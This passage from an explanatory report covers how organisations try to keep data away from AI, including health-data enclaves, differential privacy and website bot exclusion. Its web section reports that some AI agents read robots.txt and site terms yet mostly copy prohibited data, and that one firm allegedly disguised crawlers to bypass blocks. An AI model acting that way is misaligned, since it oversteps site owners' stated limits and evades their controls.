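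When a customer chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio after processing it but keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation, unless the customer deletes it sooner. People review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions. Deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily remove records of what Alexa did in response, or information held by outside developers. Amazon may also keep using systems it has trained on the deleted data. Customers cannot withdraw their contribution to these systems, although the systems are not copies of the recordings.

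Google limits how long it keeps requests by default, whereas Amazon's customers have to choose automatic deletion. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the company saves requests for 18 months if the user has turned on voice recognition and the Home History setting. While Home History is on, Google uses the activity to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. Users can turn Home History off, delete individual requests, or change the period to 3 or 36 months.

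Connected homes can record more than speech. Google lists motion, light, temperature and humidity among the data its Nest devices collect. It also lists information inferred from such data, such as when people sleep and, if they have set up the feature, how much they cough or snore. The devices may therefore keep a fairly detailed record of a person's night even if that person never speaks to the assistant.

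All this comes from the companies' own descriptions. Outsiders can test some of it, because they can monitor when a device transmits and how much data it sends. They have no comparable way to confirm that a company deleted a transcript from its computers after 30 days.

### Protections that hold up better

The 2020 experiments also monitored both the speakers' lights and their network traffic and found no sign that the devices record everything, which supports the companies against a common suspicion. Speakers recognise the wake word on the device itself, which kept most of the sound in the room. If they had also processed whole requests locally, Amazon would have had no recordings to delete.

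End-to-end encryption protects video that does leave the home. The camera scrambles the footage, and only the customer's devices hold the key. Ring has offered this as an option since 2021. It would have stopped the employee who watched women's bedrooms, because he would have had no key. Ring's computers cannot analyse the footage either, so customers who turn encryption on lose some features. This conflict is stronger for a cloud-based voice assistant, which has to process the content of a request to answer it.

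Deletion tools are useful even if they sometimes fail, because thieves, courts and new AI models can't access a recording that a company has already deleted. Automatic deletion is probably better than manual deletion because nobody has to remember to do it.

Security labels help buyers compare products. Singapore has run a four-level scheme since 2020, with harder tests at each level. Such schemes mainly assess how well a device resists attackers. A label that also listed every sensor would have disclosed the microphone in Nest Secure, but buyers can't learn from a label what the company will do with its software years after the sale.

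Most households with these devices have no known misuse to report, though some misuse may have gone undetected. Ring sells millions of cameras, and the 55,000 accounts were a small share of its customers. But a company can find misuse only if it keeps records of access, and for years Ring did not. The women whose bedrooms the employee watched presumably did not know about it at the time and would have reported no problem.

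### How far these cases generalise

Nobody can calculate from publicised failures how often smart-home devices fail to work as promised, because the cases are not a random sample. Reporters, regulators and lawyers look for things that went wrong, so devices that work as promised make no news. The cases also come mostly from a few very large American companies, which attract more lawsuits and research than obscure makers of cheap cameras.

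The bias also runs the other way, because several of these failures came to light only by luck, and similar ones without that luck would remain unknown. A colleague happened to notice the Ring employee's conduct. Labellers happened to post the Roomba pictures, and someone passed them to a reporter. The leftover Nest video became public because of a kidnapping that made national news.

The cases are better evidence of where companies' promises fail than of how often they fail. Apart from the accidental activations and the attacks on Ring accounts, the companies caused the problems by what they left out of a specification, kept on their computers, showed to their staff and contractors, or later changed. More secure devices would have prevented few of these problems. None of the cases involved a microphone that its owner had disconnected with a physical switch, but this is only modest evidence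 that such switches work, because few people use them regularly.

In a room that no AI should observe, what a device can send therefore matters more than what its maker promises to do with the data. The owner can monitor the device's traffic or unplug it, but the promise depends on how the company behaves over many years, including under future managers and when future AI systems could benefit from the data.

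## Data enclaves and what their answers reveal

A data enclave lets approved users analyse records on computers that the custodian controls, and take away only the results that the custodian agrees to release. It is a compromise, because a health service that locked its records away completely would end the research that depends on them. In Britain, most enclaves are called trusted research environments.

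The results are useful because they depend on the records, so they can reveal something about the people in those records even if every record stays inside the enclave.

### One request through OpenSAFELY

Custodians often assess an enclave with a framework called the Five Safes, which the Five Safes website presents as five questions:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data?
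- Safe people: can the custodian trust the users to behave appropriately?
- Safe data: could the data themselves reveal who someone is?
- Safe settings: does the facility limit mistakes and unauthorised use?
- Safe outputs: do the results avoid disclosing anything about individuals?

OpenSAFELY, a service that the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute developed for research on GP records in England, applies all five. A researcher who wants to know whether people with asthma see their GP more often in cold weeks would first apply to NHS England, which runs the health service. The institute's *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non covid research from today* (2026) announced that applications unrelated to COVID-19 could start in February, with the first window closing on April 30. A safe project that uses NHS data must also be in the public interest, as the institute's *The ‘Five Safes’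 Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains.

The researcher also needs accreditation, which requires a course from the Office for National Statistics. According to *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (Bennett Institute, 2023), the course covers data security, personal responsibility and the basics of preventing individuals from being identified in published statistics.

Next, the researcher writes the analysis code using randomly generated dummy data. The finished code runs on the real records inside a secure data centre. The Bennett Institute (2025) stresses that researchers never get direct, unconstrained access to the records, and that the records never leave the centre.

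OpenSAFELY reviews results in a system called Airlock before they leave the enclave, a step known as output checking. Researchers must first protect their own results, usually by hiding small counts and rounding the others, and they may request the release of only the results that the project needs. Two trained checkers then review the request and can ask for changes, and the system records the exchange. Many results never leave the secure environment, but those that are approved move to a server outside it.

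Researchers can see results before the checkers approve them, so some unchecked information leaves the enclave in their memory. Only a rule limits what they do with it. OpenSAFELY forbids users to write down anything about the data, or to share unchecked results through screen-sharing or recording tools. That wording also seems to cover an AI assistant that captures the screen.

The custodian has to judge the five safes together, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The Five Safes website gives the example of a file that anyone may download. The publisher cannot control who uses the file or why, so all the protection has to come from anonymising the data. An enclave can hold more detailed records because it also controls the people, the place and the results.

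### UK Biobank without an output check

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers. Nearly all researchers have had to use its cloud platform since mid-2024, according to a report by its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). Policies and technical controls restricted them from downloading participants' records, but they could still download their results, and nobody checked what those results contained.

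In April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found three listings. In two cases, someone not registered on the research project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes people altered the records and then exported them in all three cases. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data, though the committee acknowledges it had little opportunity to verify the facts independently.

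Controls on people and settings had failed in at least two of the cases, and there was no output check to catch the mistake. The precautions on the data still helped, because the records contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers, so a buyer would have had to work out who the participants were.

UK Biobank already knew about the gap. Its February tender notice, *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026), sought a company to help build an automated check on data leaving the platform. The committee expects that once a check is in place, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". That seems too confident, because the people in these cases had altered the data first. A check should stop someone from taking out a plain table of records, but a checker can't stop altered data they don't recognise.

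UK Biobank closed the platform in response. In the notice *UKB-RAP* (2026), its chief executive, Collins, promised a phased reopening from September. Researchers would at first be unable to download results, and people would then check a limited number by hand until the automated system arrived in early 2027. The reopening was delayed, and on October 22 Collins wrote that an independent security company had found the platform secure but that government approval was still outstanding, as reported in Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on December 16 to hear about a "staged reopening". Three exports therefore led to a closure that halted thousands of projects for at least six months.

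A new check also doesn't protect copies that researchers have already downloaded. From 2012, UK Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own computers if they agreed to delete it when their project ended. The committee now wants researchers to confirm the deletions, with audits of some of them. Until then, little more than that agreement prevents someone from giving an old copy to an AI.

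### Ten salaries minus nine

Output checkers look for results that reveal too much, but two results that are harmless on their own can reveal confidential information when combined. Suppose an enclave holds payroll records and releases totals only for groups of at least five people. One researcher learns that ten staff in a department earn a total of £412,000. Another learns that nine of them, everyone except the newest recruit, earn a total of £367,000. Subtracting one total from the other gives the recruit's pay, £45,000.

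This disclosure can be accidental, since the second researcher may have had a good reason to leave out recent recruits. To prevent it, the checker would have to compare each new result with every earlier one. A thousand released totals make 499,500 pairs, and some disclosures come from combining three or more totals. The checker would also need to know what other organisations had published about the same people.

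Refusing a request can also reveal information. If groups must have at least five people, a refusal on those grounds shows that the group has four or fewer.

No checking procedure can stop useful answers from revealing something about the records. An answer that revealed nothing would have to be the same whatever the records contained, as noninterference requires, so it would be useless. The custodian can only limit how much each answer reveals and about whom.

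Adding small random errors to the answers often fails to keep individuals' data secret, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003. They considered a database with one secret yes-or-no fact about each person, such as whether they have a particular diagnosis. An outsider may ask how many people in any chosen group have the diagnosis, and receives slightly wrong counts. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, an outsider who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost all the secrets with an ordinary amount of computing.

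For a database of 10,000 people, the square root is 100, but 100 is not an exact safety limit because the theorem describes what happens as databases grow. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of people.

This result is more worrying for a website that answers questions automatically than for OpenSAFELY, where each request has to serve an approved project and pass two checkers. The checkers would probably notice a request for tens of thousands of oddly chosen groups. Researchers understandably complain that human checking is slow, but the slowness also protects the data.

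### Differential privacy

In 2006, Nissim and three colleagues, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith, published a way to measure and limit what an answer reveals about any one person. It is now called differential privacy. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's record and the other does not. Let M be the procedure that answers a question, using some randomness. M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible answers,

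Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Either database can be D, so the same limit applies to leaving the record out. If ε is 0, no record affects the answers, which is noninterference again.

The limit also applies to what an observer can conclude. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a person is in the database, and then sees the answer.

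| ε | Maximum change in any answer's probability | Highest possible confidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |

A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accurate answers. In the payroll example, suppose the custodian caps each salary at £100,000 when calculating totals and sets ε at 1. A standard method then adds a random error averaging £100,000, up or down, to each total. Subtracting the total for nine staff from the total for ten would no longer give a useful estimate of the recruit's pay, but the department's total would be nearly useless as well. For a company with 10,000 staff on similar pay, the same error would be about 0.02% of the total. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about large groups much better than small ones.

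The losses add up, so ten answers at ε = 1 can reach a total ε of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, that is hardly a limit. A custodian who wants to keep the guarantee has to cap the total ε and stop answering when researchers reach the cap, which is awkward for an enclave meant to support research for decades.

Differential privacy also permits conclusions about people in general. If a study finds that new recruits at a company earn around £45,000, an observer can guess one recruit's pay even if that recruit's record was never in the database. The promise of no inference would rule out this guess, but differential privacy guarantees only that a person's participation in the study makes little difference to what others can learn about them.

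### An AI that reads the released results

An AI outside the enclave sees only what the output checkers have approved. However capable it is, it cannot extract from a table anything that the table and its other sources don't contain. But it can search thousands of published tables for combinations that single out one person and compare them with whatever else it can find about that person, which a human snoop would rarely have time to do.

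This makes a checker's job harder, and more training will not fix the problem. The checker approves a result based on what people can do with it now, but nobody can recall it once it is public. UK Biobank's committee wants outside research on how easily someone could re-identify participants that accounts for "next generation AI models". It complains that the existing literature lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". Custodians therefore do not know how large their safety margin is or how fast it is shrinking.

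With differential privacy, the limit holds regardless of the observer's computing power or what else they know, including facts that come out later. It is therefore a strict guarantee that should hold even against a far more capable AI, provided that the software adds the errors correctly and the custodian counts every release against the budget. For enclaves like these, it is so far mostly an option. UK Biobank's committee lists it among the measures that the proposed research should examine.

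### Models trained inside and then exported

Researchers increasingly want to take a trained AI model out of an enclave instead of a table of results. A hospital might use patient scans in an enclave to train a model that spots tumours, and then want to run the model in its own clinics. The scans stay in the enclave, but training has adjusted the model's weights to fit them, so the weights may contain information about particular patients.

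A model may behave differently on records it was trained on, so someone who tests it could infer that a certain person was in the data. If everyone in the data had the same disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* adds that people can sometimes reconstruct part of the training data from a model. A trained model may therefore count as personal data in law. Overtraining may cause these leaks by accident, or a malicious researcher may have hidden data in the model.

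Checkers can read a table or a graph, but they cannot tell by reading a model's millions of weights whether they contain a patient's data. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* warns that this could weaken the "safe outputs" part of the framework unless checkers get new tools. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models for disclosure as "very much a specialist activity".

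One such tool is SACRO-ML, free software described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022). One part of it checks the planned training settings before anyone spends money on training, and warns of combinations that are likely to make the model memorise data about individuals. Another part runs several simulated attacks on the finished model and measures how much information leaks. The paper also explains why an average is a poor guide to the risk. A model might reveal almost nothing about most patients but a great deal about one with an unusual condition, and output checkers are supposed to protect that patient too.

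Some enclaves now have formal procedures for checking models before export. Eastern England SDE (2026), a regional NHS data enclave, tells researchers to document a model's purpose and training before asking to export it. Checkers use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for revision or refuse the request. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes similar practice at the University of Dundee, where staff attack each model and base the decision on the worst result. They also ask about the size of the model file, presumably because a larger file can hold more data.

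Two frameworks cover more than the moment of release. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson) used workshops with researchers, data owners and the public to develop a risk assessment for models. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out 28 recommendations covering a project from design to release. Each recommendation is assigned a priority and a responsible party, such as the researcher or the enclave's operator. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so a low-risk model needs less scrutiny than one trained on psychiatric notes.

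These procedures are a clear improvement on treating a model like any other file. But a simulated attack shows only what today's known attacks can recover, and the exported model may stay in circulation for years as attacks improve. Training with differential privacy would put a lasting limit on how much the model can leak, though it usually makes the model less accurate. Another option, which Crespi-Boixader and colleagues include, is to keep the model behind a secure query system instead of handing over its weights. The custodian can then monitor how people use the model and withdraw it, though its replies could still reveal training data.

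The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), which connects long-running population studies to official records, has the strictest policy. It never allows a model to leave its enclave, because the weights might contain participants' data (UK LLC, 2025). This rule is much easier to enforce than a judgement about each model, but it also prevents a hospital elsewhere from using a model that might have helped its patients.

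### AI analysts inside the enclave

An AI can also do the researcher's job inside the enclave, reading the records, writing code and correcting its own mistakes. Enclaves usually have no internet access, so researchers cannot send records to a commercial chatbot. But someone can install a downloadable model on the enclave's own computers.

A group mostly from University College London tested whether such models are good enough and described the results in a guest article for DARE UK, a programme that supports research with sensitive data. They used Next Steps, a study that has followed the same people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written thousands of lines of code to turn its raw survey answers into 102 usable variables. The group gave the same kind of work to models that run on consumer hardware.

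Even the best models succeeded on at most 87.9% of the tasks. The smaller models made more "silent" errors, in which the code runs normally but gives the wrong result. Output checking is designed to catch results that could expose a participant, not these errors, so a wrong average can pass as easily as a correct one.

The group hopes that enclaves will offer local models to their users. One of its members works at UK LLC, which has tightened its rules on models. In December 2025, UK LLC let researchers apply to bring in a pre-trained or custom-built model for an approved project. The May version of its rules (UK LLC, 2026) bans bringing in any pre-trained or partly trained model. Researchers may still use AI methods inside the enclave if their project's approval covers them, but adding AI to a project already under way requires a new application. UK LLC cites the risk of disclosure, biased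 results and public concern, and expects to relax the rules as understanding improves.

The December version also raised the concern that modern models can predict a vast range of medical outcomes. A project approved to study asthma could easily end up predicting dementia, which participants never agreed to. This would be a failure of "safe projects" even if no record left the enclave.

Rules of this kind have to cover software that works offline. HIC's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* defines AI tools to include both online services and offline applications. If the definition covered only online services, a researcher might reasonably think a model on a disconnected machine was allowed.

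If a custodian admits an AI analyst, the enclave no longer excludes all AI. It confines one AI, and output checkers decide which of its results can leave. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an AI agent could accidentally expose private data through its outputs. These outputs are what Lampson called legitimate channels, which the custodian has to leave open. Checkers would also have more to read, because an AI could produce more tables in an afternoon than a human analyst does in a month. UK Biobank already expects manual checking of human analysts' outputs to be "very resource intensive". A second AI could help with the checking, but then two AIs would have access to unreleased results.

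OpenSAFELY's design suggests a way to get some of the benefit of an AI without letting it into the enclave. Researchers develop their code on dummy data, so an AI outside could write that code without seeing any patient's record. The code would still cross the boundary, and somebody would need to read it before running it. The promise of no observation would hold as long as nobody showed the AI the unreleased results.

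### Hardware that hides data from its operator

Even with all these controls, the custodian has to trust whoever runs the computers. Many enclaves run on machines rented from a cloud company, whose administrators could in principle look at the data while a program is working on them. Encrypting the stored files does not prevent this, because an ordinary program has to decrypt the data to use them.

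A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer in which the hardware isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Typically, the processor encrypts whatever the program keeps in memory, so an administrator who inspects it should see only unreadable data. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* describes the aim as preventing even privileged users from reading data during processing.

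The data owner, who may be in another country, also needs evidence that the protected area exists and is running the right program, which remote attestation provides. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have. The owner checks the signature using the chip maker's public information and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the owner sends the key that unlocks the data. The method assumes that nobody, including an AI, can forge the signature.

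A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the program is an AI model, the owner can confirm that it is the same model they tested last week. The model still reads every record unencrypted, because it could not analyse them otherwise. Trusted execution environments hide data from the machine's operator, but not from an AI that the owner has approved. An owner who wants no AI to read the records has to refuse to approve any program that contains one.

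The same limit applies to secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Two employers could use it to compute total pay for ten staff without exchanging payrolls, but anyone who also had the total for nine of them could still work out the tenth person's pay by subtraction.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system meant to add the missing control over the AI itself while keeping the protection from the operator. Omega runs many AI agents inside protected hardware, isolates them from one another and supervises every interaction they have with the outside. The owner writes a policy on which data each agent may use, which tools it may call and which other agents it may contact. The policy is software, though, and its author has to foresee what an agent might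 try.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to certain servers could read protected data or produce a false attestation. An AI without a body or a human helper could not do this, but the cloud company's technicians have physical access every day. A hospital that rents such a machine still has to trust the company to control who enters the building.

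## Websites and online communities that try to exclude AI

A data enclave admits a few approved researchers, but a public website has to serve strangers, and its owner sees only the requests that their software sends. Some owners object to companies training AI on their pages, and others object to the cost of serving bots. Online communities may want their members to talk to people. The table lists the main methods of excluding AI, roughly from weakest to strongest.

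| Method | What it checks | What it cannot check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| robots.txt | Nothing, because it only lists the owner's wishes | Whether a bot reads the list or obeys it |
| Crawler blocking | Whether a visitor's declared name, network address or behaviour matches a bot's | Whether an AI is operating what looks like a person's browser |
| Human-verification test | Whether the visitor can do something that people find easy | Who or what uses the site afterwards |
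| Login | Whether the visitor holds the account's password or device | Whether the account's owner is the one using it |
| Personhood credential | Whether an issuer has accepted the account's owner as a distinct person | Whether that person or an AI writes the posts |

These methods affect only future visits. If a crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, has already added a page to a public collection such as Common Crawl, AI developers can still train on that copy.

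### Requests in robots.txt

Since 1994, site owners have been able to give bots instructions in a text file called robots.txt. The owner names a bot, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the pages it may or may not fetch. The server will still send a forbidden page to any bot that requests it. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the web collections researchers examined, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

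In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the file on a busy university website every two weeks. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then asked most of them to stay out of all but one section, and finally asked bots to stay out of the whole site. Average compliance was 62% with the delay, 31% with the partial ban and 26% with the full ban. The 62% figure overstates the bots' obedience, because many were already waiting that long before they were asked to.

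Bots from the large AI companies varied widely in compliance. OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's ClaudeBot fully complied with the full ban. Apple's bot complied 4% of the time, although Apple had promised to respect robots.txt. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its bot complied 3% of the time. Some of the violations may have come from other bots using a well-known bot's name. The experiment covered one site in early 2025, and its compliance figures include only bots that identified themselves, which probably behave better than those that don't.

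*State of the AI Bots* (2025), a report by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, found that 13.26% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. According to Digiday, TollBit's figure was 30% by the fourth quarter. Part of the rise may come from site owners forbidding more pages, which would increase violations even if the bots behaved as before.

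Companies also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. When someone asks a chatbot about a web page, the company's software may fetch that page immediately, without crawling the rest of the site. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that such fetches grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. OpenAI argues in its documentation that because a person starts each of ChatGPT-User's visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic makes no such exception. Kim and colleagues had recorded a promise from OpenAI that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt, so the bot's perfect score in 2025 is weak evidence of how it behaves now. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports that the bot has been reaching sites that disallow it.

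An AI agent can also read the rules and break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) reports that, in tests, a GPT agent opened robots.txt every time and the site's terms of service 82.8% of the time, but complied only 14.2% of the time. When agents explained why they had copied data from a site whose terms explicitly prohibited it, they usually said that robots.txt allowed it. An owner who forbids copying in the terms should therefore at least forbid it in robots.txt too.

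Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now support a new robots.txt signal for refusing AI training, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Each company has its own timetable for honouring the signal. The signal applies to how a company uses a page after fetching it, which the site's owner cannot observe.

### Blocking crawlers

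A server can also refuse to send the page to a bot. It first has to recognise the bot, usually by its declared name, network address or behaviour. Blocking works well against a company that labels its bots honestly.

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites on its network, unless the owner allowed them. Owners could already block crawlers, but they had to know about the problem and act on it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) puts Cloudflare's share of global internet traffic at over 16%, so its default settings affect a large part of the web. The paper also cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 that help explain why publishers wanted this change. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each reader it sent to a site, OpenAI's crawler about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000.

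Some publishers go further and admit only bots on an approved list. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time do this, and *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal made a similar move in November. With an approved list, a publisher doesn't have to learn the name of every new crawler. But the list also shuts out harmless bots that nobody thought to approve, and a bot that passes for a human reader can still get in.

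A small site that blocks a bot to prevent training may also disappear from search results, because some bots have several uses. According to *terms.txt*, such bots made more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, of using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had refused its declared ones. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and closed them to all bots. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers included details from the pages. Cloudflare said some of the requests looked like those of an ordinary browser and came from IP addresses that Perplexity did not publish as its own. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

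Perplexity called the accusation a sales pitch. It said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's automated browsers for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity used that company's service only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer someone's question is acting for that person and is not a crawler. OpenAI makes a similar argument about ChatGPT-User.

The test sites are fairly strong evidence that Perplexity's product could obtain pages whose owner had refused bots, but weaker evidence of how many undeclared requests elsewhere on the web were Perplexity's, the point Perplexity disputed most directly. Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the accusation because it sells bot-blocking and had just begun a scheme for charging crawlers. Even if Perplexity was right about the traffic, its argument about users would not help an owner who wanted no AI to read the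 site, whatever the reason.

### Tests meant to tell people from machines

Many sites show suspicious visitors a puzzle called a CAPTCHA, or check in the background whether their browser behaves as it would with a person using it. For years, these tests relied on tasks that were easy for people but hard for software. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues already considered them inadequate against sophisticated AI. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research showing that the tests do not reliably stop AI agents that browse the web, though sites can still distinguish some agents by their behaviour. As of 2026, passing a test is therefore poor evidence that a visitor is human, but the tests still filter out simple bots.

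Harder tests keep out more agents but also turn away more people. Suppose 500 people and 500 agents visit a forum, and 95% of the people and 60% of the agents pass its test. The forum admits 475 people and 300 agents, so 39% of those admitted are agents. With a harder test that 80% of the people and 40% of the agents pass, the forum would admit 400 people and 200 agents. A third of those admitted would still be agents, and the number of people turned away would rise from 25 to 100. Some of those people would probably have poor eyesight or little experience with computers.

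### Logins, payments and identity checks

A login lets a site limit how much each account reads and suspend accounts that break its rules. This is a stronger barrier than a puzzle because visitors can lose their accounts, but only if they can't easily open new ones. Adler and colleagues point out that email addresses and phone numbers are too easy to obtain in quantity to prevent people from doing so. A subscription fee makes large numbers of accounts expensive, but it also keeps out poorer users and may not deter someone who makes enough money from the abuse.

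Some sites ask users for a selfie with a driving licence. AI can now produce convincing images of this kind, and the site has to collect sensitive documents just to check that a user is a real person.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a digital credential that would let someone prove they are a person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that the applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. This check relies on an offline process, such as the one for getting a passport. The holder then keeps the credential on their phone or computer. To stop people from passing credentials on, the issuer sets an expiry date or checks the holder again from time to time.

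When the holder signs up to a website, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they have a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the holder tries to open a second account with the same credential, the website receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. Another website receives a different pseudonym, and the two websites cannot link the pseudonyms, even if both cooperate with the issuer.

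According to the paper, AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and the scheme depends on both limits. If a person or an AI found a weakness in the issuer's cryptography, the issuer would have to replace it.

Several institutions would issue credentials, so that no single one decided who counts as a person online. A person could then hold a few credentials but not thousands. If a forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, nobody can honestly open more than three accounts. Running 3,000 accounts would take the credentials of at least 1,000 people. This usefully limits fake crowds, but it does not keep AI out of any one account.

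#### Objections and replies

The credentials could exclude people who have trouble proving who they are. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that websites could require credentials only for extra features, and that issuers could accept evidence other than government papers. They also argue that websites will distrust strangers more as AI improves, so people without documents could lose access anyway. That seems plausible, but if nobody believes users without a credential, an optional credential may become necessary in practice.

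Surveillance is another worry, particularly for people who criticise their governments. The separate pseudonyms are meant to prevent tracking through the credential, and issuers should keep as little information as possible and submit to audits. According to the paper, websites could still track people in the ways they do now. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents, whose posts might then be mistaken for a bot's. Having several issuers helps only if at least one is out of that government's reach.

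The objection most relevant to excluding AI is that a person can obtain a credential honestly and then hand the account to an AI. If a website lets one credential verify unlimited accounts, the paper predicts "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for bots. It proposes limiting the accounts per credential, rechecking holders regularly, and looking for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. It acknowledges that someone could still let an AI run their one verified dating profile. A forum that adopts these credentials therefore can't promise that a person wrote its posts, even though it can promise that each account has a person behind it.

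Two of the paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind Worldcoin, a project that issues proofs of personhood. The paper says it does not endorse Worldcoin or any other system.

Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Of its rivals, Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022 and Idena had several thousand. British Columbia's government was already issuing a similar credential. Worldcoin, since renamed World, opened in the US in May 2025 and announced a trial with the dating app Tinder in Japan. The sign-ups show that people will enrol, but a credential protects an online community only if websites check for it. The paper also does not settle whether any existing system meets both of its requirements, the limit on credentials per person and the unlinkable use.

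### Agents that act for a person

All these methods are harder to apply when an account's real owner has an AI use it. The owner is a person with a valid password and perhaps a personhood credential, and may have a good reason for using an AI, such as a disability that makes websites hard to use. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes people and bots as lying on a spectrum. A browser that fills in an address is near one end, and an agent that runs a person's social life while they sleep is near the other.

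Traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms rose 7,851% in a year, according to a report by HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots (cited in Fortune, 2026). The starting point was low, and crawlers that collect training data still made up 67.5% of AI traffic.

A website could try to admit AI agents only under certain conditions. Adler and colleagues suggest that a personhood credential could show that an agent works for a real person, who would lose the right to use agents on the site if their agent caused harm. This would help a marketplace that accepts agents but wants someone to be accountable for them, but not a support group that wants no AI to read its members' posts.

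### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading court case on personal agents concerns Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Perplexity declined to give the assistant's visits a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud.

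On March 9, 2026, a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

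The appeals court overturned the order on August 4. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the customer's browser loads the Amazon page, and the assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

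This arrangement also shows why a login cannot keep a page from an AI. Amazon sends the page to a customer who is entitled to see it, and the customer's computer passes it to the AI. A private forum has the same problem if any member uses such a browser, and the other members may never find out.

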